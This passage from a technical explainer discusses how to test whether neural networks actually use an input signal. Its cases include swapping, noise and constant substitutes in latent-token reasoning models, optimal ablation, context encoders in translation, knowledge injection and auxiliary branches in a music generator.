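| Zeros | The number of values and their arrangement | All of it, except what the signal's length reveals |
| A fixed constant | The arrangement and, if the constant is typical, the usual level of each value | All of it, except what the length reveals |
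| Plain Gaussian noise | The arrangement | All of it, except what the length reveals |
| Noise matched in mean and variance | The arrangement, average level and spread | All of it, except the length and any statistics copied from the example itself |
| Noise matched in norm (the overall size of a vector) | The arrangement and overall size | All of it, except the length and the size |
| Swapped signal | Everything, including how the values vary together | Only what the two examples do not share |

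The length and the statistics can leak information about the answer, as they did in the brain-to-text controls.

Zeros may not be a neutral input, because they may mean something specific to a network, just as an image made of zeros is usually black. For this reason, Wei and colleagues fill the unused positions of their image decoder with the features of a blank page. An average can also be a value that never occurs in a real signal. For example, if a value is always −1 or 1, its mean may be 0.

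Noise with the same mean and variance as the signal doesn't reproduce the relations between the signal's values. Suppose two values in the signal are always equal and each has a variance of 1. If both are replaced with independent draws from a distribution with the same mean and variance, each looks typical on its own, but their difference now has a variance of 2 instead of 0. A network that computes this difference will get nonzero results, which never occurred in training. Using the signal from another example avoids this problem, but that signal may contradict the main input.

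### Latent tokens

Many of the experiments that compare substitutes concern *latent tokens*, vectors that a model generates and feeds back to itself as intermediate steps instead of words. An ordinary language model computes a vector, called a hidden state, at each position in the text. It converts the last hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, chooses a token, and uses the vector that represents this token as its next input. In latent mode, the model skips the choice of a token and feeds the hidden state back directly:

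$$z_k = h_{k-1},$$

where $h_{k-1}$ is the final hidden state at the previous position and $z_k$ is the next input. Some systems pass the hidden state through a small extra layer first. After a fixed number of such steps, or when the model produces a marker that ends latent mode, it returns to writing words.

Developers hope the latent tokens will replace written reasoning, which takes many more steps to generate. A grade-school maths problem may need over a hundred tokens of written working but only 6 or 32 latent tokens. Here the latent positions are the input slot, and the intended signal is the reasoning about the current problem. The model can still see the question when it answers, so it could solve the problem without this reasoning.

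### A model that needs typical latents, but not its own

Wei and colleagues tested three systems of this kind on 300 grade-school maths problems. RoT (Render-of-Thought) learns to produce latent tokens that resemble the image features of a written solution. DLR-SFT restricts its latent tokens to a finite set of codes. Wei and colleagues designed the third system, CALR, to make the answer depend on the latent tokens. The model could see the question in every test. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

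| Content of the latent slot | RoT | DLR-SFT | CALR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The problem's own latents | 43.0 | 53.0 | 64.3 |
| Another problem's latents | 42.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 |
| The same constant sequence for every problem | 43.0 | 53.0 | 1.1 |
| Noise matched in norm | 1.0 | 52.0 | 1.7 |
| Slot removed | 1.0 | 51.0 | 0.8 |

When given another problem's latent tokens, RoT gave the same answer as before in 98% of cases, so the problem-specific part of the latents could account for at most two points of its accuracy on this sample. The swap almost entirely rules out that RoT reads its reasoning about each problem from the latents, which is what someone who had tested it only with noise would probably have concluded.

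Wei and colleagues distinguish interventions on the *content* of the latents from those on the *interface*. The swap and the constant change the content but leave a usable sequence in place, while noise and removal disrupt the interface. On average, the content interventions lowered RoT's score by half a point and the interface interventions lowered it by 42 points. RoT needs a suitable input in its latent slot, but that input doesn't have to come from the problem it is solving. Wei and colleagues describe its latents as interchangeable control signals.

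The average latent vector could explain this result. The latent vector for problem $i$ is $z_i = m + u_i$, where $m$ is the average over all problems and $u_i$ is the part specific to problem $i$. Swapping in another problem's latent replaces $u_i$ but keeps $m$, and so does feeding a constant that resembles a typical latent. Norm-matched noise points in a random direction, and in 1,000 dimensions its cosine similarity with $m$ is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.03$. The noise therefore removes $m$ along with $u_i$. If RoT has learned to answer properly only when $m$ is present, it will fail with noise and succeed with any other problem's latents. Keeping $m$ and randomizing only $u_i$ would test this explanation.

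Removing the latent slot lowers DLR-SFT's accuracy by only two points, or six problems out of 300. The swap changed 7% of its answers, compared with 2% of RoT's, but left its accuracy at 53%. DLR-SFT's answers are therefore sensitive to its latents, although its accuracy doesn't rely on them. Wei and colleagues' formal criterion for "latent reliance" requires only that the distribution of answers change when the latents are absent, and DLR-SFT meets it on at least some problems. In practice they judge the criterion by accuracy, so they say that DLR-SFT fails it.

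CALR fails under all four substitutes, including the swap, which has a normal form. This is good evidence that CALR uses the content of its latents. In a further test that supports this, Wei and colleagues hid the question from the answering stage but left the genuine latents in place. CALR still scored 61.9%, whereas RoT scored 2% and DLR-SFT 1%.

The drop of about 63 points overstates what the latents contribute. On the full set of 1,319 test problems, CALR scored 63.8%, which is 37.6 points higher than the 26.2% scored by a version of the same language model trained to answer without intermediate steps. CALR without its latents does far worse than that version because it was trained to take the answer from them. In part of that training, the developers hid the question from the answering stage, so the latents were its only source of information.

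### Noise that does no harm and zeros that do

In Mirage, another system with latent tokens, a constant hurt performance when it replaced the tokens, but noise did not. The tokens are supposed to act as mental images. *Imagination Helps Visual Reasoning, But Not Yet in Latent Space* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested Mirage on a planning task that requires finding a route around obstacles such as frozen lakes. The researchers tried four substitutes on versions of Mirage from two stages of its training, and gave the noise the same mean and standard deviation as the real latents.

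| Latent tokens | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 64.2 | 77.0 |
| Fixed vector | 64.0 | 77.2 |
| Genuine plus noise | 64.0 | 76.7 |
| Noise only | 64.5 | 76.2 |
| A constant close to zero | 65.0 | 35.5 |

The near-zero values more than halved the later version's accuracy, and Li and colleagues report that its output became repetitive. The fixed vector was also constant and equally uninformative about the problem, but accuracy with it was 0.2 points above normal, so the damage must come from the near-zero values themselves. The earlier version tolerated the same values, so a substitute that is harmless at one stage of training can be harmful at another.

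How much the noise result shows depends on how Li and colleagues matched the noise. They found that Mirage's latent tokens are very similar across problems, so $u_i$ is small relative to $m$. If they matched the mean and variance separately in each dimension, the noise has the form $m + u'$, where $u'$ is random and about as large as $u_i$. The expected cosine similarity between this noise and a genuine latent is approximately

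$$\frac{\lVert m\rVert^2}{\lVert m\rVert^2+\mathbb{E}\lVert u\rVert^2},$$

which is also the expected similarity between the genuine latents of two different problems. The noise would then be about as mild an intervention as a swap. If they instead used one mean and one variance for all dimensions together, the noise would destroy most of $m$, and Mirage's score of 76.2% would be more striking. In both cases the result shows that Mirage didn't need the problem-specific part of its latents.

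Li and colleagues found the same pattern in Monet, a general-purpose system for answering questions about images. They set all of its latent tokens to the same vector, at every position and for every question. Accuracy on three test collections went from 82.7% to 83.3%, from 71.1% to 70.1% and from 46.9% to 46.2%. They say that their results concern current systems and do not rule out latent reasoning in general.

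### Why one preserved score outweighs several drops

If a network keeps its accuracy with even one uninformative substitute, it did not need the signal's content to reach that accuracy. A drop with another substitute doesn't change this conclusion, because the drop may come from unfamiliar input. Mirage scored 77.2% with a fixed vector, so it did not need the signal's content to reach that score, even though it scored 35.5% with near-zero values.

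*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson) makes this argument precise. The paper studies a network's internal components, but the argument applies equally to an input slot. It calls an ablation *total* if the replacement is statistically independent of the input. In the notation used for the translator, the network computes $f(x,a)$ in place of $f(x,g(s))$, where $a$ may be constant or random but must be independent of the example. Zeros, the mean and a value from another example chosen at random all qualify. Adding noise to the genuine value is only a *partial* ablation, because the result still depends on the input.

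A total ablation can harm performance in two ways. It removes the information in the real value, which Li and Janson call *deletion*, and it may also insert misleading information, which they call *spoofing*. A spoofed network may treat the example as a different one, or it may receive a combination of inputs that never occurred in training and behave incoherently. Every total ablation removes all the information, so any difference in damage between two of them must come from spoofing. The least harmful one therefore best measures how much the information contributed to performance.

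Li and Janson find this substitute by searching for the constant that disturbs the network least:

$$a^*=\arg\min_a \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x,g(s)),f(x,a))\big].$$

One way to look for the best constant is to start from the signal's mean and adjust it by gradient descent, leaving the network's weights unchanged. If a random substitute $a$ is independent of the example, it can't do better on average than the best constant. Its expected loss is an average of the losses from feeding each value of $a$ as a constant, and an average can't be lower than its smallest term.

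For network B from the earlier example, which averages $x$ and an identical copy of it, the best constant to feed in place of the copy is 0. It gives a mean squared error of 0.25, whereas standard normal noise gives 0.5, so half of the damage from noise is spoofing. The remaining 0.25 still doesn't measure training benefit, which is zero for B, because optimal ablation fits the constant to the trained network but doesn't retrain the network to work with that constant.

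The difference can be large in real networks. Li and Janson tested GPT-2-small, a 2019 language model, on sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model must supply the recipient's name. They disabled its components one at a time. For the median component, the best constant caused 11.1% as much damage as zeros, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as a value from another example. Most of the damage that the common methods measured was therefore spoofing. Swapped values did more harm than the mean here, perhaps because a value from another sentence can point to the wrong name.

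Every total ablation therefore sets an upper limit on the damage caused by losing the information, and the lowest limit is the most informative. For RoT, the limits are 1 point from the swap, 0 from the constant and 42 from the noise, so losing the problem-specific information caused no measurable damage on those 300 problems. Removing the slot doesn't fit this scheme, because Li and Janson require the experimenter to change nothing in the network except the component's value.

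For the argument to hold, the substitute must be independent of the answer. If it leaks information about the answer, the network can keep its accuracy by using that information. The conclusion applies only to the trained network and the problems tested. A network might rely on its latents for hard problems but not for easy ones.

### Swapped reasoning in COCONUT

The choice of test problems limits what *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) can show about COCONUT (Chain of Continuous Thought). This 2024 training method replaces the steps of a written solution with latent tokens one stage at a time. Zhang, Tang and colleagues used it to train four language models with 7 to 8 billion weights, then swapped the latent tokens between questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions. For comparison, they swapped the written reasoning of models that reason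 in words.

| Model | Latent tokens: accuracy before and after the swap | Written reasoning: accuracy before and after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 8B | 60.9 → 61.0 | 62.8 → 43.4 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 39.7 → 40.6 | 75.2 → 25.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.3 → 69.9 | 75.2 → 37.3 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 74.4 → 71.0 | 70.5 → 23.7 |

Swapping the latent tokens changed between 7.8% and 23.1% of the answers, so the models were sensitive to these tokens. But accuracy hardly depended on them, except perhaps in Falcon, which lost 3.4 points. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the latent tokens act as placeholders and that the underlying language model does the reasoning.

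That conclusion is too broad for this experiment. The researchers had trained these models on ProntoQA, a set of artificial logic puzzles, not on exam questions. Many exam questions test knowledge that a language model can recall in one step, so the models may have had little need for the latent tokens. Swapping latent tokens between logic puzzles would show whether the models use them on the task where they learned to produce them. The comparison with written reasoning also has a weakness, because reasoning about another question may end by recommending a particular option, which a model could copy. Part of the drop would then be what Li and Janson call spoofing.

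Zhang and colleagues also perturbed the latent tokens instead of replacing them. They trained a linear classifier to detect a property, such as whether an instruction was malicious, from the model's hidden states. They then made the smallest change to a hidden state that would lower the classifier's estimate of that property below a threshold, and checked whether the model's response changed as intended. In LLaMA 3, it did in 50% of cases when they perturbed the written reasoning and in 5% when they perturbed the latent tokens. The rates were 57.92% and 0% in LLaMA 2, but 11.87% and 9.62% in Qwen.

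This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the swap. A minimal perturbation leaves most of the content in place, so an unchanged response doesn't show that the content was unnecessary. COCONUT also had only five latent tokens to perturb, while written reasoning usually has many more. When the researchers perturbed all the generated tokens, they succeeded in every case with three of the four models, so the number of tokens may matter as much as their type.

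### Evidence that latent tokens do contain reasoning

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, reach the opposite conclusion about COCONUT and a related method, CODI. They argue that latent tokens are compressed but faithful records of reasoning steps. Unlike Zhang and colleagues, they trained and tested on maths problems, so their models had practised using latent tokens on the task in question. They found that a simple linear map could predict the hidden states of a written solution from the latent tokens. They also intervened on the six latent tokens and measured how often the model's answer changed:

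| Intervention | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent tokens | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first latent token | 8.7% |
| Turn one early latent token towards a vector that supports the answer | 21.5% |
| Move one early latent token in the direction that most favours the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Use another problem's latent tokens | 2.5% |
| Use another problem's written reasoning | 95.0% |

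The two targeted edits are the strongest part of their case because they show that the networks can read the latent slot and that a small change there can alter the answer. But the researchers calculated the direction of the most effective edit from its effect on the correct answer. The genuine latents of different problems may hardly differ in that direction, in which case their normal content would have little influence.

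The swap tests that influence more directly, and it changed only 2.5% of the answers. Removing the latents changed about four times as many, which is a weaker form of the pattern in RoT. Chang and colleagues, however, interpret the swap as evidence that the latents pass a plan from one problem to the other, citing a "directional" score of 48.3%, against 30.0% for written reasoning. If this score counts how often the other problem's answer became more likely, a change unrelated to that answer would produce a score near 50%.

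They also used such edits to improve accuracy without retraining. Accuracy rose by between 0.4 and 1.8 points in all 120 comparisons, which covered five editing methods, both training methods (COCONUT and CODI), three language models and four test collections. Chance is unlikely to explain such consistent gains, although the comparisons share test problems and so are not independent. The gains support the claim that latent tokens can affect answers, but they do not show that the unedited tokens supplied the reasoning.

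Both sides can be partly right, since the latents may contain information that doesn't affect the answer. Wei and colleagues decoded DLR-SFT's latents into text and recovered 53% of the arithmetic steps in the correct solution, compared with 13% of the steps in another problem's solution. But DLR-SFT scored almost as well without its latents.

### A swap that predicts the wrong answer

Many kinds of disruption can lower accuracy, so a drop alone is ambiguous. An experimenter can reduce the ambiguity with a swap that should lead to one particular wrong answer. Wei and colleagues did this with CALR, which generates its 32 latent tokens in four blocks of eight. They chose pairs of problems with the same final answer but different first intermediate results.

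Suppose the original problem requires $3 \times 4 = 12$ and then $12 - 2 = 10$, while the other requires $5 + 2 = 7$ and then $7 + 3 = 10$. If the swap transfers the intermediate result 7 into the original problem, CALR should calculate $7 - 2 = 5$. Copying either problem's final answer would give 10, and a swap that only disrupted the calculation would rarely give exactly 5.

The researchers replaced the second block with the other problem's second block and let CALR generate the remaining two. In two sets of 120 problems, it gave the predicted answer in 75% and 80% of cases. When they instead chose pairs with the same intermediate result but different final answers, CALR kept its original answer in 87.5% and 82.5% of cases, as often as when they replaced the block with itself. Unfamiliar input could not explain this pattern, so this experiment is much stronger evidence that CALR uses its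 latents than the fall to 1.4% after a complete swap.

### When any input at all is a distraction

Noise can lower a score even when the task doesn't require the signal. In *When Silence Matters* (2025), models that accept both sound and text answered text-only questions while receiving irrelevant audio. Silence, artificial noise and everyday sounds all reduced accuracy, and silence disturbed the answers about as much as artificial noise did. Longer and louder audio did more harm.

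Comparing real audio with noise would therefore overstate the value of the real audio, since part of the gap would come from the harm the noise does. If the system can run without audio, the experimenter should also test it that way. In the tests of the SimpleB2T brain decoder, running the language model alone served the same purpose.

### Uniform noise in place of spike counts

The code of doom-neuron, a project in which living neurons on a chip help to play the video game *Doom*, offers a practical exercise. One of its controls replaces the neurons' spike counts with uniform noise. A spike count is the number of electrical pulses that an electrode records in a short period, so it is always a whole number. Suppose the noise lies between 0 and 1, and suppose the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the simplest model of random events that occur at a steady rate. The comparison then depends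 on how active the neurons are:

| Input | Mean | Variance | Exactly 0 | 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0% | 0% |
| Counts from quiet neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 90.5% | 0.5% |
| Counts from moderately active neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 60.7% | 9.0% |
| Counts from very active neurons | 4 | 4 | 1.8% | 90.8% |

Even when the means agree, the noise has only a sixth of the variance of the counts and never produces an exact zero, which is the most common count. When neurons are very active, the noise is also too small. Suppose a decoder multiplies the counts from ten independent electrodes by 0.1, adds them, and uses the sum to decide whether to shoot. Real counts give an average sum of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.63. The noise gives an average of 0.5, more than five standard deviations lower. The decoder might then never shoot, and the player's score could drop sharply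 even if the neurons' activity had no relation to the game.

If the score stayed the same under uniform noise, these differences wouldn't matter, because the decoder would have reached that score without the neurons' information. If the score fell, the experimenter should repeat the test with real counts recorded in other games. Moving all the electrodes' counts for a given moment together preserves the relations between electrodes, which shuffling each electrode separately would destroy. The replacement counts should not come from a few seconds earlier in the same game, since the player may still be facing the same enemy.

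An all-zero input is worth adding to the test when the neurons rarely fire. If ten independent electrodes each have a mean count of 0.1, all ten are silent in about 37% of periods, so all-zero inputs will have been common in the decoder's training data. With a mean count of 4, they would almost never have occurred, and each electrode's average count would be a better constant to try.

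## Why a module fed noise can still improve the network

An auxiliary module can raise a network's score even when its input contains nothing useful. Moon and Brenner's speech recogniser made fewer errors with fusion modules that received only zeros than with no fusion modules. One common explanation is *regularization*, which means anything in training that limits overfitting. A network overfits when it learns patterns in its training examples that don't recur in new ones, and random disturbances during training make those patterns harder to learn. But a module also adds weights and often involves extra training, which could raise the score without any noise.

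### A second encoder for the previous sentence

A program that translates one sentence at a time lacks information that an earlier sentence may contain, such as what "it" refers to. Some researchers therefore added a second encoder, called the context encoder, to read the previous sentence. In *Does Multi-Encoder Help?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) tested whether such systems benefit from that sentence. They connected the context encoder in two ways. In the "Inside" design, the decoder, which writes the translation, draws on both encoders. In the "Outside" design, the system merges the two encodings before the decoder uses them.

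They trained each design with three kinds of context: the true previous sentence, words drawn at random from the vocabulary, and one fixed sentence that accompanied every example. Each system received the same kind of context in testing as in training, so the comparison measures training benefit. They also varied dropout, a form of regularization that sets a random share of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. These are the English-German results for the Inside design, in BLEU (overlap with a human translation):

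| System | Dropout 0.1 | Dropout 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| No context encoder | 28.9 | 30.2 |
| True previous sentence | 29.7 | 31.0 |
| Random words | 29.9 | 30.7 |
| One fixed sentence | 29.3 | 30.8 |

All three contexts beat the baseline, and the true one had no consistent advantage. The same was true of the full experiment, which covered two designs, four language pairs and two dropout rates. Averaged over these 16 comparisons, the true context scored 0.07 points lower than random words.

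Li and colleagues then switched off the context encoder in the trained English-German systems with dropout 0.3, leaving the main network to translate alone. The Inside system trained on true context still scored 31.0, and the Outside system rose from 30.7 to 31.1. Both beat the baseline's 30.2, so the gain must come from better weights in the main network rather than from the context encoder's work at test time.

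Another experiment removed the context encoder and added Gaussian noise to the main encoder's output during training. This system scored 30.9 on English-German, slightly above the 30.7 of the Outside system with true context. Combining true context with noise also gave 30.9. The paper concludes that the context encoder acts as a noise generator and that the gains come mainly from more robust training.

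### Why noise in training can reduce errors

Suppose a linear model predicts $y$ as $w \cdot x$, where $x$ is a list of inputs and $w$ a list of weights. In training, we add noise $\varepsilon$ to the inputs. Each component of the noise is independent, with mean 0 and variance $\sigma^2$, and we draw new noise at every pass. The expected squared error on one example is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y-w\cdot x)^2 - 2(y-w\cdot x)\,\mathbb{E}[w\cdot\varepsilon] + \mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2\big].$$

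The middle term is 0 because the noise has mean 0. In the last term, the products of different components average to 0 and only the squares remain, which add up to $\sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2$, where $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y - w\cdot(x+\varepsilon))^2\big] = (y-w\cdot x)^2 + \sigma^2\lVert w\rVert^2.$$

On average, training with noisy inputs is the same as training with clean inputs and a penalty on large weights, which statisticians call ridge or Tikhonov regularization.

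For example, network B gave weights of (0.5, 0.5) to two identical inputs, and the weights (3, −2) would give the same predictions. With noise of standard deviation 0.3 ($\sigma^2 = 0.09$), the penalty is $0.09 \times 0.5 = 0.045$ for the first pair and $0.09 \times 13 = 1.17$ for the second. Training with noise favours the first pair, which is also safer if the two inputs ever differ slightly.

Small weights also help when data are scarce. Suppose a model has a single input whose mean square is 1, a true weight of 0.5, and ten training examples whose targets contain random errors of variance 2.5. Without input noise, the fitted weight varies around 0.5 with a variance of $2.5/10 = 0.25$. Input noise divides the fitted weight by $1+\sigma^2$, so noise with $\sigma^2 = 1$ halves it. The weight is then 0.25 too small on average, which adds $0.25^2 = 0.0625$ to its expected squared error, but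 its variance falls to $0.25/4 = 0.0625$. Its expected squared error is therefore 0.125, half the value without noise.

With a thousand examples, the same noise is harmful. The variance without noise is only 0.0025, while the error with noise is still about 0.063, because the noise shrinks the weight as much as before. Even the best amount of noise would lower the error by only about 1%. This agrees with the results of Li and colleagues, who increased the training data for Chinese-English translation from 500,000 to 5 million sentence pairs. The Inside system with random context and the system with Gaussian noise stayed slightly ahead of the baseline, but their lead gradually shrank.

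A similar result holds for nonlinear networks. *Quantum machine learning* (2017) credits Bishop with first linking input noise directly to Tikhonov regularization, in 1995. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) derives a penalty proportional to $\sigma^2\lVert\nabla_x f(x)\rVert^2$, where the gradient $\nabla_x f$ measures how strongly the output responds to small changes in the input. For a linear model, the gradient is $w$. The derivation assumes that the noise is small and that the network already fits its training examples.

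### A slot that training can close

The derivation applies to the Gaussian noise experiment because that noise went directly into the numbers that represent the sentence. If the noise enters through a separate input slot, the penalty applies to that slot's weight instead of $w$. As in the two-network example, training can set the slot's weight to 0, which leaves $w$ as it would have been without noise. A module fed noise therefore regularizes the main network only if some of the noise keeps reaching the values that later layers use. Li and colleagues did not measure how much the context encoder's output varied, so their results don't show how much noise it added.

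If the noise explanation is right, stronger dropout should leave the module less to contribute. The Inside design's average advantage with true context did fall, from 0.75 points at dropout 0.1 to about 0.5 at dropout 0.3. But nearly all of that decline came from Chinese-English, where the advantage shrank from 1.4 to 0.3 points. It stayed at 0.8 for English-German and grew from 0.3 to 0.6 for French-English. Li and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

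### The fixed sentence and the second training stage

The result for the fixed sentence is harder to explain by noise, because the sentence contains no randomness yet scored only 0.06 points lower than random words over the 16 comparisons. Random words were therefore not necessary for whatever the module contributed.

Dropout inside the context encoder could supply the missing noise. In its usual form, dropout sets a value $a$ to 0 with probability $p$ and otherwise scales it to $a/(1-p)$. The mean remains $a$, but the variance becomes $a^2p/(1-p)$, which is $0.11a^2$ at a dropout rate of 0.1 and $0.43a^2$ at 0.3. The encoder's output therefore changes from one training step to the next even when the sentence is fixed. One could test this by training the fixed-sentence system with dropout switched off only in the context encoder. If the gain remained, noise from the module could not be the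 cause.

Extra training is another possible cause. To build their context systems, Li and colleagues first trained an ordinary sentence-level translator, then added the context encoder and continued training. They chose this two-stage procedure after a trial on English-German with the Outside design and dropout 0.1, where the system scored 28.5 when trained in one stage and 29.6 when trained in two, compared with 28.9 for the baseline. They do not report giving the baseline a second stage, so some of the improvement may have come from continued training that would have helped the ordinary translator just as much.

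The second stage is probably not the whole explanation. A system trained in one stage scored 29.3 when its context encoder shared most of its weights with the main encoder. But sharing also changes how the main encoder learns, since the same weights must process two sentences. Neither the 29.3 nor the 29.6 isolates the effect of noise.

The experiments provide strong evidence that these systems gained little or no BLEU from the content of the previous sentence. It is plausible that they improved because the context encoder produced noise, and the Gaussian-noise experiment shows that noise can produce a gain of this size, but dropout and unequal training could also explain the gain.

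### Pronouns translated without their context

BLEU might miss a real benefit, because the previous sentence often matters for only one word. For example, the German word for "it" can be *er*, *sie* or *es*, depending on the grammatical gender of the noun it replaces. *A Large-Scale Test Set for the Evaluation of Context-Aware Pronoun Translation* (Müller, Rios and colleagues, 2018) contains 12,000 sentences that require this choice, 4,000 for each pronoun. The translator only scores translations it is given. It passes an item if it assigns a higher probability to the correct German sentence than to both versions with a wrong pronoun, so guessing gives 33%.

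The test can detect translation systems that use context. *Context in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that context-aware systems beat sentence-level ones on it by up to 20 percentage points, while BLEU hardly changed. In *Diving Deep into Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a system that processes two sentences together with a single encoder scored 33.9 points higher than a sentence-level one.

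In *A Case Study on Context Encoding*, Appicharla, Gain and colleagues (2023) applied this test to the Outside design. They trained one translator with the previous two sentences as context and another with two random sentences from the training data. Both scored 46%. They concluded that a translator can learn to use information from surrounding sentences even when its training context is random, and that the context encoder might therefore not be generating noise.

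That conclusion needs a sentence-level baseline, which they don't report. An equal score could also mean that neither translator used the context. The breakdown by pronoun points that way. The translator trained on random context was right on 87% of the *es* items but only 18% of the *er* items and 33% of the *sie* items, so it mostly preferred *es*, which is also by far the most common translation of "it" in the training data that Müller and colleagues examined. The next table compares both translators with a rule that always chooses *es*, calculated from the make-up of the test set:

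| Sentences between "it" and its noun | Always *es* | Trained on true context | Trained on random context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (same sentence) | 36% | 71% | 70% |
| 1 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 2 | 42% | 45% | 46% |
| 3 | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| More than 3 | 75% | 62% | 68% |

Both translators do well only when the noun is in the sentence they are translating. The 68% in the last row is probably high because three quarters of those items have *es* as the answer. Appicharla and colleagues interpret it as a sign that random context helps a translator learn long-distance connections, but the translators received only the previous two sentences, so a noun more than three sentences back wasn't in their input.

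In a more informative experiment, the researchers gave the finished translators the sentence itself as its own context. On news text, the translator trained on random context fell from 22.7 to 14.1 BLEU, and the one trained on true context fell from 22.9 to 16.9. They argue that a mere noise generator would not produce such differences. The drop does show that the translators had not learned to ignore the context input, but the noise explanation also requires this. A translator can learn to tolerate the usual variation in its context encoder's output and still fail when that output is unusual. And when the researchers replaced true context with random context at test time, no BLEU score changed by more than 0.2 points.

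### Random facts in place of relevant ones

Systems for *knowledge injection* show the same pattern. They look up the people, places and things mentioned in a text in a database of facts and feed the matching facts to a language model. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, fine-tuned and tested several such systems with relevant facts or with facts drawn at random from the database. They used 12 data sets and ran each experiment five times. For some of the systems they also tried Gaussian noise. The scores below are F1, which combines the share of correct answers among those given with the share of right answers found:

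| Injected content | K-BERT, medical terms | ERNIE, types of entity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5 | 73.56 |
| Relevant facts | 94.00 ± 0.18 | 75.33 ± 0.41 |
| Random facts | 93.89 ± 0.33 | 75.37 ± 0.31 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.79 ± 0.32 | 75.07 ± 0.06 |

The last three rows are so close that the relevance of the facts seems to have helped training very little. It is less clear that noise caused the improvement over the first row, because Fu and colleagues copied those scores from earlier papers. Unlike the plain language model in that row, ERNIE had also received knowledge during its original training, before the fine-tuning that they varied, so its lead may come from that earlier stage.

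They propose that the models treat the injected facts as noise because the databases are too large and complicated. To test this, they replaced the facts with short descriptions from a much smaller collection of concepts, such as "Grumpy Cat, cat, animal". On FewRel, a data set about relations between entities, relevant descriptions scored 87.34, random ones 83.43, and BERT, a language model, 84.89 without any injection. The random descriptions scored below plain BERT, so uninformative input doesn't improve every network. On the entity-type task, by contrast, the relevant descriptions led by only 0.38 points.

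### Music branches with nothing to process

The clearest case of a module that seems to help without any random input comes from a music generator. In *Instrumental Text-to-Music Generation with Auxiliary Conditioning Branches*, Koh (2026) adapted ACE-Step 1.5, a song generator, to write instrumental music from text descriptions. The original has one branch for lyrics and another for timbre, the characteristic sound of a voice or instrument. Instrumental music has no lyrics, and the training data contained no reference recordings for timbre, so in every example Koh fed the lyric branch the same placeholder, "[Instrumental]", and the timbre branch zeros.

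Koh also trained the system without the two branches, which reduced it from 499 to 371 million weights. A third version had no branches either, but used 23 layers in the main network instead of 16, for a total of 489 million weights. Several judges rated the results, including AudioBox, an automatic measure of audio quality, and the AI model Gemini 3 Pro:

| Version | AudioBox enjoyment | Gemini enjoyment | Human preference (1–5) |
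|---|---|---|---|
| With both branches | 6.92 | 3.08 | 2.75 |
| Lyric branch switched off after training | 6.66 | 3.07 | 2.90 |
| Timbre branch switched off after training | 6.81 | 3.07 | 2.75 |
| Trained without branches, 16 layers | 6.45 | 1.94 | 2.15 |
| Trained without branches, 23 layers | 6.50 | 2.60 | 2.65 |

Removing the branches before training did more damage than switching one off afterwards. Koh infers that the branches contribute mainly during training, and that extra layers recover only a marginal part of the loss. The extra layers did recover only about a tenth of the loss in AudioBox's enjoyment score, but they recovered more than half of the loss in Gemini's ratings and five sixths of the loss in human preference, so added capacity may explain much of the benefit. The human scores come from one person, who rated 20 clips per version. Koh also never switched off both branches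 at once after training, which would be the proper comparison for training without both.

Since their inputs never change, the trained branches produce the same vectors for every piece of music. An engineer could store those vectors and delete the branches without affecting the output. During generation, the main network takes weighted averages of these vectors and the ones that represent the text. The weights must add up to 1, so the constant vectors could serve as a neutral place to put weight when the text is irrelevant to a particular moment. Koh suggests a similar role, calling the branches "anchors", but leaves the mechanism open. Replacing the branches with a few directly trained vectors would show whether the constants are enough or whether the additional layers also matter during training.

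### Random targets that brought no gain

*ALOHA* (Rudd, Ducau and colleagues, 2019) shows that an uninformative addition can also have no effect. The paper trained a network to detect malicious files and added outputs rather than inputs. During training, the network also had to predict how many antivirus companies had flagged the file, what each of nine companies had decided, and what type of malware it was. With the false alarm rate held at 1 in 100,000, the share of malicious files detected rose from 42.7% to 73.5%.

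Rudd and colleagues suspected that the additional outputs might simply be regularizing the network, so they replaced the informative targets with uninformative ones. One version predicted a random label, computed from each file's contents but unrelated to whether the file was malicious. Others predicted a second copy of the main label, or that label converted to −10 or 10. None improved detection significantly, and the converted label appeared to reduce it.

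The random label failed because training could cancel most of its effect, just as it can close a slot full of noise. The network's best response was to predict a probability of 0.5 for every file, and its final layer learned to do so regardless of the layers below, so those layers had little to learn from the random label. The detector also had about 9 million training examples and already used dropout, so it probably had less to gain from further regularization than a translator trained on 329,000 sentence pairs. Rudd and colleagues mention that Caruana found a modest benefit from duplicate targets in the 1990s, and suggest that the larger scale and complexity of their own task may explain the difference.

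### Baselines for capacity, training and noise

An experimenter who wants to know where a module's benefit comes from needs several versions of the network, each compared with the one before it:

| Version | What its improvement over the previous version measures |
|---|---|
| Main network as first trained | (starting point) |
| Main network with tuned dropout and as much training as the full system | Better training |
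| Main network with as many extra weights as the module has | Added capacity |
| Module with a constant input and no dropout inside it | The module's structure |
| Module with fresh noise as input | Regularization by noise |
| Module with the intended signal | Training benefit of the signal |

The second version is easy to forget, because adding a module to a finished network usually involves training the network further. *Balancing Global Quality and Pronoun-Specific Feedback for Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2025), for example, reports that its sentence-level translator had no matching period of continued training, so it does not present its comparison as an estimate of what context alone contributes.

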